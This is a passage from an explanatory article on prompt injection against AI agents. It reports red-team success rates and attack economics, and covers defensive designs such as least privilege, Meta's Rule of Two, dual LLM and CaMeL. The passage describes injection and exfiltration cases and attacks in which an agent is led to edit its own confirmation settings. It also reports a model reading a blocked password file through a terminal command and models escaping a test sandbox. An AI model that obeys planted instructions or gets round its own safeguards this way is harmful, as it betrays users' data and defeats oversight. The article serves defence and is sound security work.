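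Two months later, Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks from newer competitions, for a total of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. On this version of the test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 4.8% of the time, up from 2.0% in July. The rate for Fable 5, another Anthropic model, rose to 6.5% from the 2.8% that The Decoder had reported. The added attacks are the most likely reason for the increases. The September test also let Anthropic's other safety filters pass some requests to an older model, but this did not raise the success rate for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A risk assessment that used the July figure for Opus 5 would have been wrong by September, even if the developer had changed nothing.

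Fable 5.1 did better, with an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. The rate within 15 attempts again varied by task, from 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen to 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. The best model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, and most of the rest fell between 24% and 53%.

Comparable figures for the newest models are scarce. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) indicate that its system card again has a section on injection. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). That is about one failure in 10,000 for direct injection and one in 35 for indirect injection, the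 kind that threatens Alice. OpenAI's figures cannot be compared directly with Gray Swan's, because a score depends on how hard the test's attacks are.

OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published success rates by number of attempts for GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The security company PromptArmor has tested one version of Gemini 4, Gemini 4 Carbon, on *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark on which attacks against that model succeed. If so, the model may resist most attacks, or the other benchmarks may be too weak. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding ones that succeed.

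### Why fifteen attempts are not fifteen times as dangerous

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For Opus 5 in July, *p* was 0.2%, which gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, but Gray Swan measured 2.0%. Rounding in the published 0.2% doesn't fully explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest value that rounds to it, would give 2.2%. The measured rate is also lower than the calculated one for other models.

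| Model and month of test | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, September | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

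The measured figure is lower every time because some scenarios are easy to attack and others are nearly impossible. After the first success in an easy scenario, further successes there do not raise the figure, and further attempts at a nearly impossible one mostly fail. Mathematically, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* is concave in *p*, so its average over scenarios with different values of *p* is never more than its value at the average *p*.

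An extreme case comes surprisingly close to the July result. Suppose that 27 of the 28 scenarios were immune and the remaining one gave way 5.6% of the time. The average success rate for one attempt would be 0.2%. After 15 attempts, the attacker would have a 58% chance of having succeeded in the weak scenario, which averages to 2.1% across all 28. Gray Swan's real results are probably less lopsided, but the example shows why the gap isn't necessarily good news, since the formula overstates the danger for the average application by understating it for the weak ones.

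Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February system card for Opus 4.6, an older model, operating a graphical interface. The first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic used in its July test. If the February test also used 14, the attacker failed all 200 attempts in three scenarios without safeguards and six with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in every scenario.

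### An attacker that practises

Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that improves through search, reinforcement learning and human help. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer models with 200 attempts per scenario. In July, it succeeded against Opus 5 in only 0.56% of attempts, but at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's inspection of incoming material switched on, those figures fell to 0.18% and 4 of 40.

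Small counts like these are noisy. With the same inspection switched on, Mythos 5 was breached in 11 scenarios instead of 8, although the share of successful attempts fell slightly. A difference of three scenarios is too small a basis for choosing between two models or two safeguards.

In the September card's repeat of the test, Opus 5 did much worse, with injections succeeding in 2.68% of attempts and in 27 of 40 scenarios. The most plausible cause is that the older Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5. Anthropic runs filters that look for misuse of its models in hacking or biology, and when one reacts, Opus 4.8 answers instead of the model the user chose. The filters never redirected a request from Sonnet 5, and injections against it succeeded in 7 scenarios in both cards.

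In the clearest example, 9.26% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A filter meant to prevent a different kind of harm had made injection more likely to succeed, and Anthropic says it is working on the interaction. Anyone choosing a model for its resistance to injection therefore needs to know which model will answer, and to test the application exactly as users will run it.

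Attackers also improve. Gray Swan has since trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic says this version produces "high absolute rates" of success and assumes a more powerful attacker than is likely in practice, but intends to make it the main coding test. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment in February. By July, Shade was succeeding in 7.03% of its attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding scenarios. We can't tell from these two results whether the newer model was easier to attack or the test had become harder.

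### From a rate to a number of incidents

Suppose that *N* people use an agent, each of their agents meets *a* injections a year, and each injection succeeds with probability *p*. The expected number of successful injections in a year is

$$N \times a \times p$$

If 10 million users each encounter one injection a year and 0.2% of injections succeed, there would be 20,000 incidents a year. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1%, there would be 10,000. The browser test is consistent with anywhere from 0 to 230,000 incidents, if its upper limit of 2.3% applies to each encounter.

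The least certain term is *a*. If only one user in a thousand encountered an injection in a year, the 20,000 would become 20. No test of a model can measure *a*, because it depends on how many people write injections, where they put them and how many agents read those places. It can also change suddenly if somebody finds a profitable attack.

The expected number of incidents doesn't depend on whether they are independent, but their timing does. Every copy of a popular model has the same weaknesses, so an injection that works on one user's agent will often work on another's. Twenty thousand incidents a year could mean about 55 a day, or a single web page could cause all 20,000 in one day, and a company prepared for 55 a day might not be able to handle that.

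### Is a low rate good enough?

Willison has argued for years that vendors who claim to stop 95% of attacks are reporting a failing grade, because attackers don't send a random sample of possible attacks. They look for one that the defense misses and then use it.

The test results support him on several points. In July, Shade got past Opus 5 in a third of the coding scenarios within 200 attempts per scenario, although fewer than 1 attempt in 150 succeeded. Real attackers can also experiment in private. Someone who wants to attack a browser agent's users can subscribe to it, test attacks on their own account and send out only the version that works, so victims and their security staff never see the hundreds of failures. Anthropic's point that attackers don't know the target's setup is more reassuring for a summariser used inside one hospital than for a product anybody can install.

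OpenAI is more hopeful. Its December 2025 post on the Atlas browser compared prompt injection to scams, which nobody expects to eliminate but which people can make rarer and harder to carry out. OpenAI repeatedly searches for new attacks and defends against them. The attacking model that produced the resignation email proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses the record to revise the injection and tries again. When this finds a new type of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it, strengthens the surrounding safeguards and releases the update.

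OpenAI has some advantages over attackers. It can see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, and it can spend more on computing than most criminals. If it finds a weakness first, it can fix it for every user at once. Anthropic's results suggest that this general kind of work has an effect. In the browser test without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. On the refreshed Gray Swan test, it fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1.

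Whether a lower success rate deters attackers depends on what each attempt costs. Each attempt on a Bunq customer cost two cents. If one attempt in 20 worked, each deceived customer would cost the attacker 40 cents. If one in 500 worked, the cost would be €10, which is still cheap if the customer's account holds a month's salary. Attempts by email cost close to nothing, so the same 25-fold increase changes little. The main expense is then finding an injection that works, which the attacker pays for once however many people receive it.

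The comparison with scams is therefore most convincing for crude attacks sent to everybody. Hardening will stop many of these, as spam filters stop most spam, and ordinary users will benefit. The comparison is weaker for an attacker who wants one company's contracts and can spend a month looking for a way in. It also leaves out the differences between people that help make scams bearable. A trick that fools one bank customer will fail with many others, but an injection that works on one copy of a model has a good chance of working on all of them.

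Neither side expects the rate to reach zero. OpenAI wrote in the same post that injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The Decoder mentioned that statement when it reported that Opus 5 had a rate of zero in the browser.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Much less is known about real attacks than about tests. The best-documented case of 2026 is the attack on Cline. A success rate would have helped little in predicting it, because a single successful injection was enough.

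Most other evidence of attacks in the wild comes from companies that sell protection against them. The emails Barracuda found and the websites Zscaler found are evidence that people are attempting injection, but calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many assistants read the text and how many followed the injected instructions. PromptArmor says it models its test attacks on real ones its threat researchers discovered, but such a benchmark measures how well those attacks work in its scenarios, and their frequency in the wild remains unknown.

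No public body appears to count victims of prompt injection the way police forces count reported fraud. Researchers often find weaknesses, such as EchoLeak, rather than crimes.

A lack of reports is weak evidence that injection rarely succeeds, because victims may not notice an attack. An agent can send a file to a stranger and then give its user a normal summary of the day's mail. The theft would appear in the record of its tool calls, but these records are long and few people read them. Reported incidents are probably the ones that are easy to notice, such as an unwanted program on thousands of computers, and less visible data thefts may be missing from the count.

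## Limiting what the tool can read, reach and change

A developer can limit what a successful injection can do without knowing how often injections will succeed. Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task requires. It works even if the attacker controls every word the model writes, because ordinary software blocks any call the tool has no permission to make. Removing a privilege from *P*, the set of privileges the tool holds, can therefore lower the maximum harm.

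### A stranger's mail, a stranger's privileges

David C quotes a simple version of the rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Once a model has read text that someone wrote, it should be allowed to do only what that person could do. Nobody would give an outsider access to privileged tools, so a model that has read an outsider's email shouldn't have access either.

Suppose the text in front of the model comes from *n* parties, and *Q*ᵢ is the set of things party *i* could do without the model's help. The tool may then use only

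$$P' = P \cap Q_1 \cap Q_2 \cap \dots \cap Q_n$$

A stranger can send Alice a message and do little else. Once her assistant has read a stranger's email, it is therefore allowed to show her text but not to search her archive, delete anything or send mail as her. The stranger gains almost nothing over writing to Alice directly, except that the text now appears in the assistant's summary, which she may trust more than the email.

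Under the formula, one newsletter in a batch of twenty messages also reduces the whole batch's privileges to the newsletter's. The party isn't always the person in the "From" line, because a colleague may forward a stranger's text, or a criminal may have taken over a supplier's mailbox. To be safe, the developer has to count everyone who could have written any part of what the model reads.

This rule is too strict for most email assistants. An assistant that searches Alice's archive for background while reading a stranger's message breaks it, even if the assistant cannot send anything out.

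### What least privilege stopped in a test

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, measured the effect of removing unneeded tools. Alhindi ran an agent on seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and used the kernel to control which functions the agent could call. A kernel is the core program that controls what every other program on a machine can reach. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does things like pay a bill while reading material that contains an attacker's planted instruction. Alhindi ran each of the 249 combinations of task and attack three times.

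In a second test, a script replaced the model and made every call the attacker needed. This simulates an attacker with full control, which is the assumption used to work out the maximum harm.

| Measure | Every function allowed | Only the task's functions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded against the model | 48% | 7% |
| Attacks that succeeded with the script in control | 248 of 249 | 67 of the same 248 |
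| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 68% | 58% |

The fall from 48% to 7% is weak evidence about current products, because the model was GPT-4o mini, which is old and small and follows injections readily. The script's results are more informative because they don't depend on how readily a model follows injections. The kernel stopped 73% of the attacks by a fully hijacked agent. The other 67 attacks used only functions that the user's own task needed, so they correspond to the minimum harm.

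The effect on task completion is less certain. Alhindi found no statistically significant loss of completed tasks, but a test of only 37 tasks could easily miss a real loss of ten percentage points. The test was also a best case for least privilege, because Alhindi took the permitted functions from the benchmark's own solution to each task. A developer who has to set permissions before knowing what Alice will ask for would allow more functions, so more attacks would get through.

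About half of the attacks that still fooled the model used the payment function, with the attacker as the recipient. The task needed that function to pay a bill, and the kernel checked only whether the agent could call it, not whom it paid. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which a developer can limit privileges. For Alice's assistant, they come down to these questions:

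- Does the assistant have a sending tool at all?
- Does the current step need it?
- Who may receive the message, and what may it contain?
- How much of each email does a search return to the model?
- If the assistant hands work to another agent, which permissions go with it?

Alhindi's kernel answered only the first question, and developers often answer even that one too permissively. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance with CISA and others, gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

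### Willison's lethal trifecta

Even after every unneeded privilege is removed, the remaining ones can be dangerous in combination. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an agent is open to data theft if it can see private data, reads untrusted content and has some way of sending data to an outsider.

Theft by injection requires untrusted content, private data and outside communication, so removing any one of them blocks it, however good the injection is. Without untrusted content, the attacker has no way to give the model instructions, and without private data, there is nothing to steal. If outside communication is removed, a hijacked model can still find Alice's payslips and copy them into its answer, but only Alice will see them.

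Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, considers outside communication by far the easiest element to restrict without making the system much less useful, and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts it. An email assistant would be of little use if it couldn't read email or see anything private.

It is harder to be sure that every way for data to leave is closed. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let an agent send messages to the user's own inbox without asking. Only the user received these messages, but they could contain images from outside websites, which loaded when the user opened the message. As in EchoLeak, an injection could use the image requests to leak data, in this case links for downloading the user's files.

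The trifecta also covers only data theft. An injection could make an agent pay the attacker €1,000 or delete Alice's archive without disclosing any data.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, extends the idea to those cases. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

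- **[A]** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **[B]** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **[C]** It can change state or communicate externally.

"State" here means anything a system has stored, such as a file, a setting or an account balance. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta wants a person to approve the actions or another reliable method to check them.

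Meta's Email-Bot could become safer in any of three ways. Applied to Alice's assistant, they look like this:

| Configuration | What the assistant can do | What this prevents | What Alice gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| [BC] | Reads mail only from trusted senders, searches her archive, sends mail freely | A stranger's injection never reaches the model | Help with mail from anyone new |
| [AC] | Reads any mail and sends freely, but only in a test environment | The attacker finds nothing of hers to steal or damage | Help with her real inbox |
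| [AB] | Reads all her mail, sends only to trusted recipients or after she approves the draft | The attacker can't receive what the model finds | Automatic replies to new people |

[BC] suits someone whose correspondents rarely change. Its protection depends on the list of trusted senders, and a friend stays on that list even if a criminal controls their account.

[AC] is nearly useless for email but makes more sense for browsing. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode, where the agent visits websites without the user's credentials. A hijacked agent in this mode can still click and type, but it can't open the user's bank account. Willison calls the mode "very smart" and works in a similar way with coding agents.

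For most people's email, [AB] is probably the best choice. Alice keeps the summaries and the search, and loses only automatic replies to strangers.

### Sessions and one-way switches

A session in Meta's sense begins with a fresh context window, the text a model receives when it chooses its next token. This includes the user's request, the emails the model has read and its own earlier output. A stranger's email can influence every later step while it stays in the window. Deleting the email may not help, since the model could have repeated an instruction from it in its own notes.

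An agent can sometimes change configuration within a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts in [AC], doing research on the web. It then moves to [AB] when it gains access to internal systems and permanently loses the ability to communicate. The agent has all three properties over the course of the session, but it can never send anything out after seeing private data.

The switch has to be one-way because the web pages stay in the context window. If communication were turned back on, an instruction on the first web page could make the agent send out whatever it had since found in the internal systems. To communicate again, the agent needs a new session that carries over neither the web pages nor the private data.

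*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs about small model agents that lock their tools at different moments. One agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then locks its tools, so an injection in the email can send the secret before the lock. Another agent locks its tools after reading the email but before reading the secret. It also fails, because the injection can act as soon as the agent has read the email and send any private data that was in the agent's memory at the start. An agent that locks its tools before reading the email passes.

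The second failure matters for Meta's example because the switch from [AC] to [AB] is safe only if the research phase starts with no private information, including in the user's request and any saved notes. If Alice explains her medical history and then asks the agent to search the web, the agent has [B] from the start.

Dongol also modelled an agent that works in a loop and regains its tools each round. The agent fails if the old email is still in the context and passes if each round starts a fresh session.

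### Where the rule falls short

When Meta published the rule, its diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison liked the rule a lot but objected to the label for [A] and [C], since an agent without access to private data can still do harm by changing things. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without [B] can write to and communicate with other systems freely, but not sensitive ones. Meta changed the label to "lower risk" and described the rule as a minimum bar, not a sufficient level of security.

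Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply. An agent that can damage something important has [B] by definition, so the developer has to know in advance which systems matter and whether the agent can reach them. Cline's bot might have seemed to have only [A] and [C] based on its permissions, but it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which gave it [B]. Developers can therefore use the rule to interpret the inventory, but not to replace it.

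[AB] also has weaknesses. Barracuda's invoice contains a fake instruction to change a supplier's bank details, which an [AB] assistant would include in Alice's summary. Alice can make payments, so she would supply the missing [C].

Sending only to trusted recipients doesn't prevent every harmful message either. The resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration went to the chief executive, who would be on any employee's list of trusted recipients. Dongol proves a general version of this for a simple agent that may fetch only one approved web address, with no data attached. An injection can't make the agent leak anything, but it can make the agent fetch the address when nobody asked it to. This hardly matters for a web page, but it might for a payment. A list of approved payees stops an injection from paying a criminal's account, but not from paying the electricity company twice.

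The rule also applies to one agent at a time. Alhindi built a team of five agents to handle a small firm's invoices. One read suppliers' email, another compared invoices with the firm's records, two more approved and made payments, and a coordinator managed the bank's list of payees. Each agent satisfied the Rule of Two on its own, but the team as a whole violated it.

Alhindi's check for a whole team starts with a diagram of the agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can pass text to the second, directly or by writing to a record that the second reads. The next step is to follow the arrows from every agent that reads untrusted text, and from every agent that reads private data. The team breaks the rule if both searches reach an agent that can change something. In the invoice team, they reached four of the five agents.

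To test this, Alhindi sent the team a genuine invoice with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's account number. The email agent and the invoice agent passed the note on to the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account number in 7 runs. The attacker received no money, because the team had already approved the invoices with the old account numbers, but the next payment to that supplier would have gone to the wrong account.

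Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracted the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email and passed on nothing else. In 40 more runs, the note never reached an agent. This worked because the team needed only those four facts from each email, so it wouldn't work for an assistant that has to summarise a customer's complaint.

### Data written after reading untrusted text

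Suppose Alice's assistant reads a stranger's email on Monday and, following an instruction in it, saves a note that Alice wants copies of her contracts sent to a certain address. On Tuesday she starts a new session in [BC], where the assistant can send mail but reads only mail from trusted senders. The assistant also loads its notes. If they count as trusted, the stranger's instruction is now in a session with both [B] and [C], even though the assistant followed the Rule of Two on both days.

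The note therefore has to count as untrusted, and so does everything else the assistant wrote after reading the email. This is an application of taint tracking, a security technique that marks any data an outsider could have influenced and anything a program produces from marked data. It is hard to tell which parts of a language model's input influenced which parts of its output, so the only cautious choice is to mark all of the output.

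McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, recommends in *Inside the lethal trifecta* treating every write to an agent's memory as a security event, because a poisoned note works like a back door in every session. McKerchar also says that no automated method reliably detects such notes. An attacker can word one so that it looks like an ordinary preference and does nothing until the user mentions their bank.

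Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" doesn't specify whether changing state includes writing to the agent's own notes. It should, because an assistant that processes untrusted input and can access sensitive systems or private data, but can't send anything, could otherwise save an injected instruction in its notes for a later session that can send data out.

The objection to strict tracking is that the mark spreads. An assistant that reads mail from strangers every day will soon have marked all of its notes, then the calendar entries it made from them, then every draft that mentions one of those appointments. After a month, a [BC] session could read almost nothing. Some developers would prefer a score to a simple mark, so that a mildly suspicious calendar entry could still be used with mildly sensitive data. A score would be more convenient, but an attacker would look for text that scores well, and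 the developer would again be relying on a success rate.

A better way to limit the spread is to remove the mark only at a check that the attacker can't influence. Alice could read the note and confirm it. Or ordinary software could reduce an email to a date and a time, which leaves no room for an instruction, although the date may still be false. Keeping fewer notes also helps. An assistant that remembers nothing from one day to the next will ask Alice the same question twice, but a stranger can't plant an instruction for it to follow on a later day.

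### Limits that the model can't change

A developer could write "never send mail to strangers" in the assistant's instructions. This may lower the chance that an injection succeeds, but it doesn't lower the maximum harm, because the assistant can still send that mail. If the mail software refuses unknown addresses, it blocks mail to strangers whatever the model writes. David C recommends this kind of deterministic safeguard, one that doesn't use a language model.

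Most ways to limit what the tool can do are ordinary computer security measures. The simplest is read-only access. An assistant that only summarises mail can sign in to the mail server with permission to read messages but not to send or delete them.

Another limit is to give each session access to only one user's data. *Reducing The Impact of Prompt Injection Attacks Through Design* (Hamiel, 2023) suggests asking whether a hijacked model would affect one person or many, since an injection that deletes the whole company's email is far worse than one that deletes only Alice's. Alice's assistant should therefore sign in as Alice, not as an administrator who can open every mailbox.

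Credentials, the passwords and keys that give a program access to other systems, should expire quickly. The Cline attacker used a credential that had stayed valid for eight days after the company tried to replace it. One that expired after an hour would no longer have worked. The software also has to check permissions at every call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit a permission decision that was correct when the agent started but is now out of date.

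Keeping the credential from the agent entirely is safer still. In one arrangement McKerchar describes, the agent calls a tool by name and a separate program adds the credential. But if the agent still writes the web address, an attacker can make it send the request, including the credential, to the attacker's own server. The separate program should therefore write the whole request and let the agent fill in only a few fixed fields. The drawback is that somebody has to define every such tool in advance, and the agent can't make requests those tools don't cover.

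Fixed lists of recipients and websites close many ways out, but only if someone maintains them and thinks about what each entry allows. Several lists have failed in instructive ways, according to Willison:

- Salesforce's AI agent could load images only from approved sites. One approved address had expired, so researchers registered it themselves and received customers' details.
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved sites, including Anthropic's own. PromptArmor showed that an injection could supply the attacker's Anthropic account key, so that the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account on an approved site.
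- Claude's tool for fetching web pages refused addresses that the model had made up, which should have stopped it from putting secrets in an address. It could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out its user's name by following them.

Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way, and Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability. Choosing one of 26 links conveys log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, which is enough to specify one letter, so a ten-letter name takes ten clicks. Data can leak through any free choice that an outsider can observe, even if the model can't write any of the address itself.

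A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can touch. This protects everything outside, but McKerchar points out that it doesn't stop an agent from misusing the tools and passwords it needs inside. Sandboxes also have flaws. Alhindi mentions that in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment through a fault in the software that was supposed to be their only connection to the outside. Proofs about a kernel such as seL4 reduce this risk, but they hold only for particular configurations, which don't include the one Alhindi's prototype used.

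A restriction has to cover every way the tool could get at what it protects. Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked its model from opening certain protected files, including one with passwords. In a PromptArmor demonstration that Willison describes, the model was blocked, then read the password file with a terminal command, which the restriction didn't cover.

The agent must also be unable to change its own limits. GitHub Copilot's agent mode asked the user before it ran a terminal command but edited project files without asking. As Dongol explains, one of those files held the agent's settings, including one that turned off all confirmations. An attacker could put a comment in source code that made the agent change that setting and then run any command. The editor now asks the user before the agent changes the settings file.

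## Designs that stop untrusted text from choosing actions

Developers can let an assistant keep its sending tool when it reads a stranger's email by separating the model that reads the email from whatever decides what to do next. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They add that the agent's output shouldn't cause harm later either, for instance through a link that carries private data.

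They describe six patterns for arranging models and ordinary software, some of which meet the principle more fully than others. Meta's Rule of Two removes an ability for a whole session, but an agent built on one of these patterns may still be able to send mail after reading a stranger's email.

### Action-selector

In one design, the model reads the user's request and picks from a list of actions the developer wrote in advance. The actions' results never go back to the model. Suppose Alice's assistant offers "show today's messages", "show my next appointment" and "open the password settings". When she asks what's new, the model picks the first, and the mail program displays the messages. A stranger's email never reaches the model, so instructions in it can't affect which action the model picks.

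An attacker could still persuade Alice to paste hostile text into her request, but that text could at most make the model select the wrong action from the list. The drawback is that the model can't work with any material it would have to read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that, for an assistant that organises the files on a computer, this pattern would lose most of the benefit of using a language model, such as finding files from a loose description of their contents.

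### Plan-then-execute

Here the model writes a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. Software then runs the list and refuses any call that isn't on it. The model can read the results as they come in and use them to fill in blanks in the list.

In the paper's example, the user asks the assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The plan has two steps:

1. Read today's calendar.
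2. Send an email to john.doe@company.com, with the text still to be written.

Suppose an attacker has sent the user a calendar invitation with an injection in its description. The boss's address was in the plan before the model read the calendar, so the injection can't redirect the schedule to anyone else. But it can change the message, so the boss might receive a false schedule or a resignation letter like the one in OpenAI's demonstration.

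The protection depends on how much the plan specifies in advance. If the file assistant commits only to using the "find" and "move" commands, an injection can still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The assistant also can't do tasks in which one step's result determines the next step.

### Map-reduce

An agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounting department. If one model reads all the files, an attacker can use one of them to instruct the model to collect other documents and send them to the attacker.

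In the "map" step of map-reduce, software gives each file to a separate model that has no tools and can answer only whether the file contains an invoice. In the "reduce" step, software gathers the files marked "yes" and another model writes and sends the email. An attacker can get a hostile file wrongly included, which a fake invoice could also achieve, but can't use it to affect the decision about any other file.

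This works only if the model that writes the email doesn't read the files. Ordinary software should attach them and also hide their names from the model, since an attacker can put an instruction in a file name.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same idea to product reviews. A separate model reduces each review to fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use", and software adds up the results. A hostile review can then praise its own product but can't discredit a competitor's. The shopper loses any information that doesn't fit a category, and no model can compare one review with another.

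### Dual LLM

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models with different privileges. The privileged model reads the user's request, plans and calls tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text instead. Ordinary software passes material between them. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the software stores the summary under a name such as "$email-summary-1". The privileged model can use that name to have the summary displayed to the user, but never reads the summary itself.

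The weakness is in the stored values. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and his address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and an injection in them can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though every action it takes is one that Alice asked for.

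The privileged model also can't respond to anything unexpected in the notes, because it can't read them.

### Code-then-execute

The privileged model can write a complete program before any untrusted text arrives. For the request about the boss, the program would read the calendar, have a quarantined model format the entries, and email the result to John Doe. A program can contain loops and conditions, so it can handle requests where the number of emails isn't known in advance, such as telling all of Alice's regular collaborators about her holiday.

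An injection in the calendar can still change the text of the email. But the program also specifies where every value comes from and where it goes, so software can trace an address back to the untrusted notes that supplied it. CaMeL, described below, relies on this. The drawback is that the program can't take a step its author didn't foresee.

### Context minimisation

Context minimisation is aimed at injections in the user's own request, which the other patterns do little to stop. The model turns the request into something narrower, such as a database query, and software then deletes the request from the context window. The model writes its answer from only the query and the results.

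If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount, the model searches for the latest offers, then writes its reply without the instruction in its context. This would probably have stopped Chris Bakke, who got a dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Tahoe for one dollar after instructing it to call every answer legally binding.

An injection can survive if it gets into the narrower version. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms for a doctor and then explains the doctor's answer to the patient. A hostile patient might get an instruction copied into the summary, unless software limits the summary to fixed fields. The doctor's answer also can't take account of anything the summary left out.

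| Pattern | What the model reads | What software enforces | What an attacker can still do | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The request only | A fixed list of actions, with no results returned to the model | Get the wrong listed action chosen, through the request | Summaries, search by meaning, unlisted actions |
| Plan-then-execute | The request, then tool results | No tool calls outside the plan | Change whatever the plan left blank | Steps that depend on earlier results |
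| Map-reduce | One document per model | Separate models and restricted answers | Falsify the answer about their own document | Comparisons between documents, details outside the set answers |
| Dual LLM | Privileged model: the request. Quarantined model: untrusted text | Stored values stay hidden from the privileged model | Falsify a stored value, such as an address | Reactions to what the text says |
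| Code-then-execute | As in dual LLM, but the plan is a program | Only the program's steps run | Falsify values, or influence which planned branch runs | Steps the program didn't foresee |
| Context minimisation | The request, then only a narrower version and the results | Deletion of the original request | Put an injection into the narrower version | Answers that use the full request |

### How CaMeL works

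CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", is the most developed of these designs. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in the 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it the first credible mitigation he had seen that didn't just add more AI.

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles this in four steps:

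1. The planner, a privileged model, reads only her request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, a common programming language.
2. An interpreter, a piece of conventional software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches labels recording where the email came from and who may read it.
3. A quarantined model extracts an address from the email. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from an untrusted email.
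4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy for the sending tool. If the policy requires a trusted recipient and Bob's address isn't on Alice's list, the interpreter stops and asks her.

The last two steps deal with the weakness in the dual LLM pattern. An injection can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, but the address remains untrusted and can't pass the policy check unnoticed.

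Labels combine by simple rules. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set them out for a similar system from Microsoft. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of people who may read *x*. If the agent makes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

and it may send *z* only to people in *R*(*z*). If Alice, Bob and Carol may read a contract and Bob, Carol and Dan may read some notes, only Bob and Carol may receive a summary of both. Labels for trust spread like the marks in taint tracking.

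Someone has to write these policies and keep them current. Willison worries about leaving this to users, since he struggles with such rules himself after two decades of work on application security. CaMeL can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a small model on Alice's own computer could do it, and the company running the planner would never receive her mail.

### What AgentDojo measures

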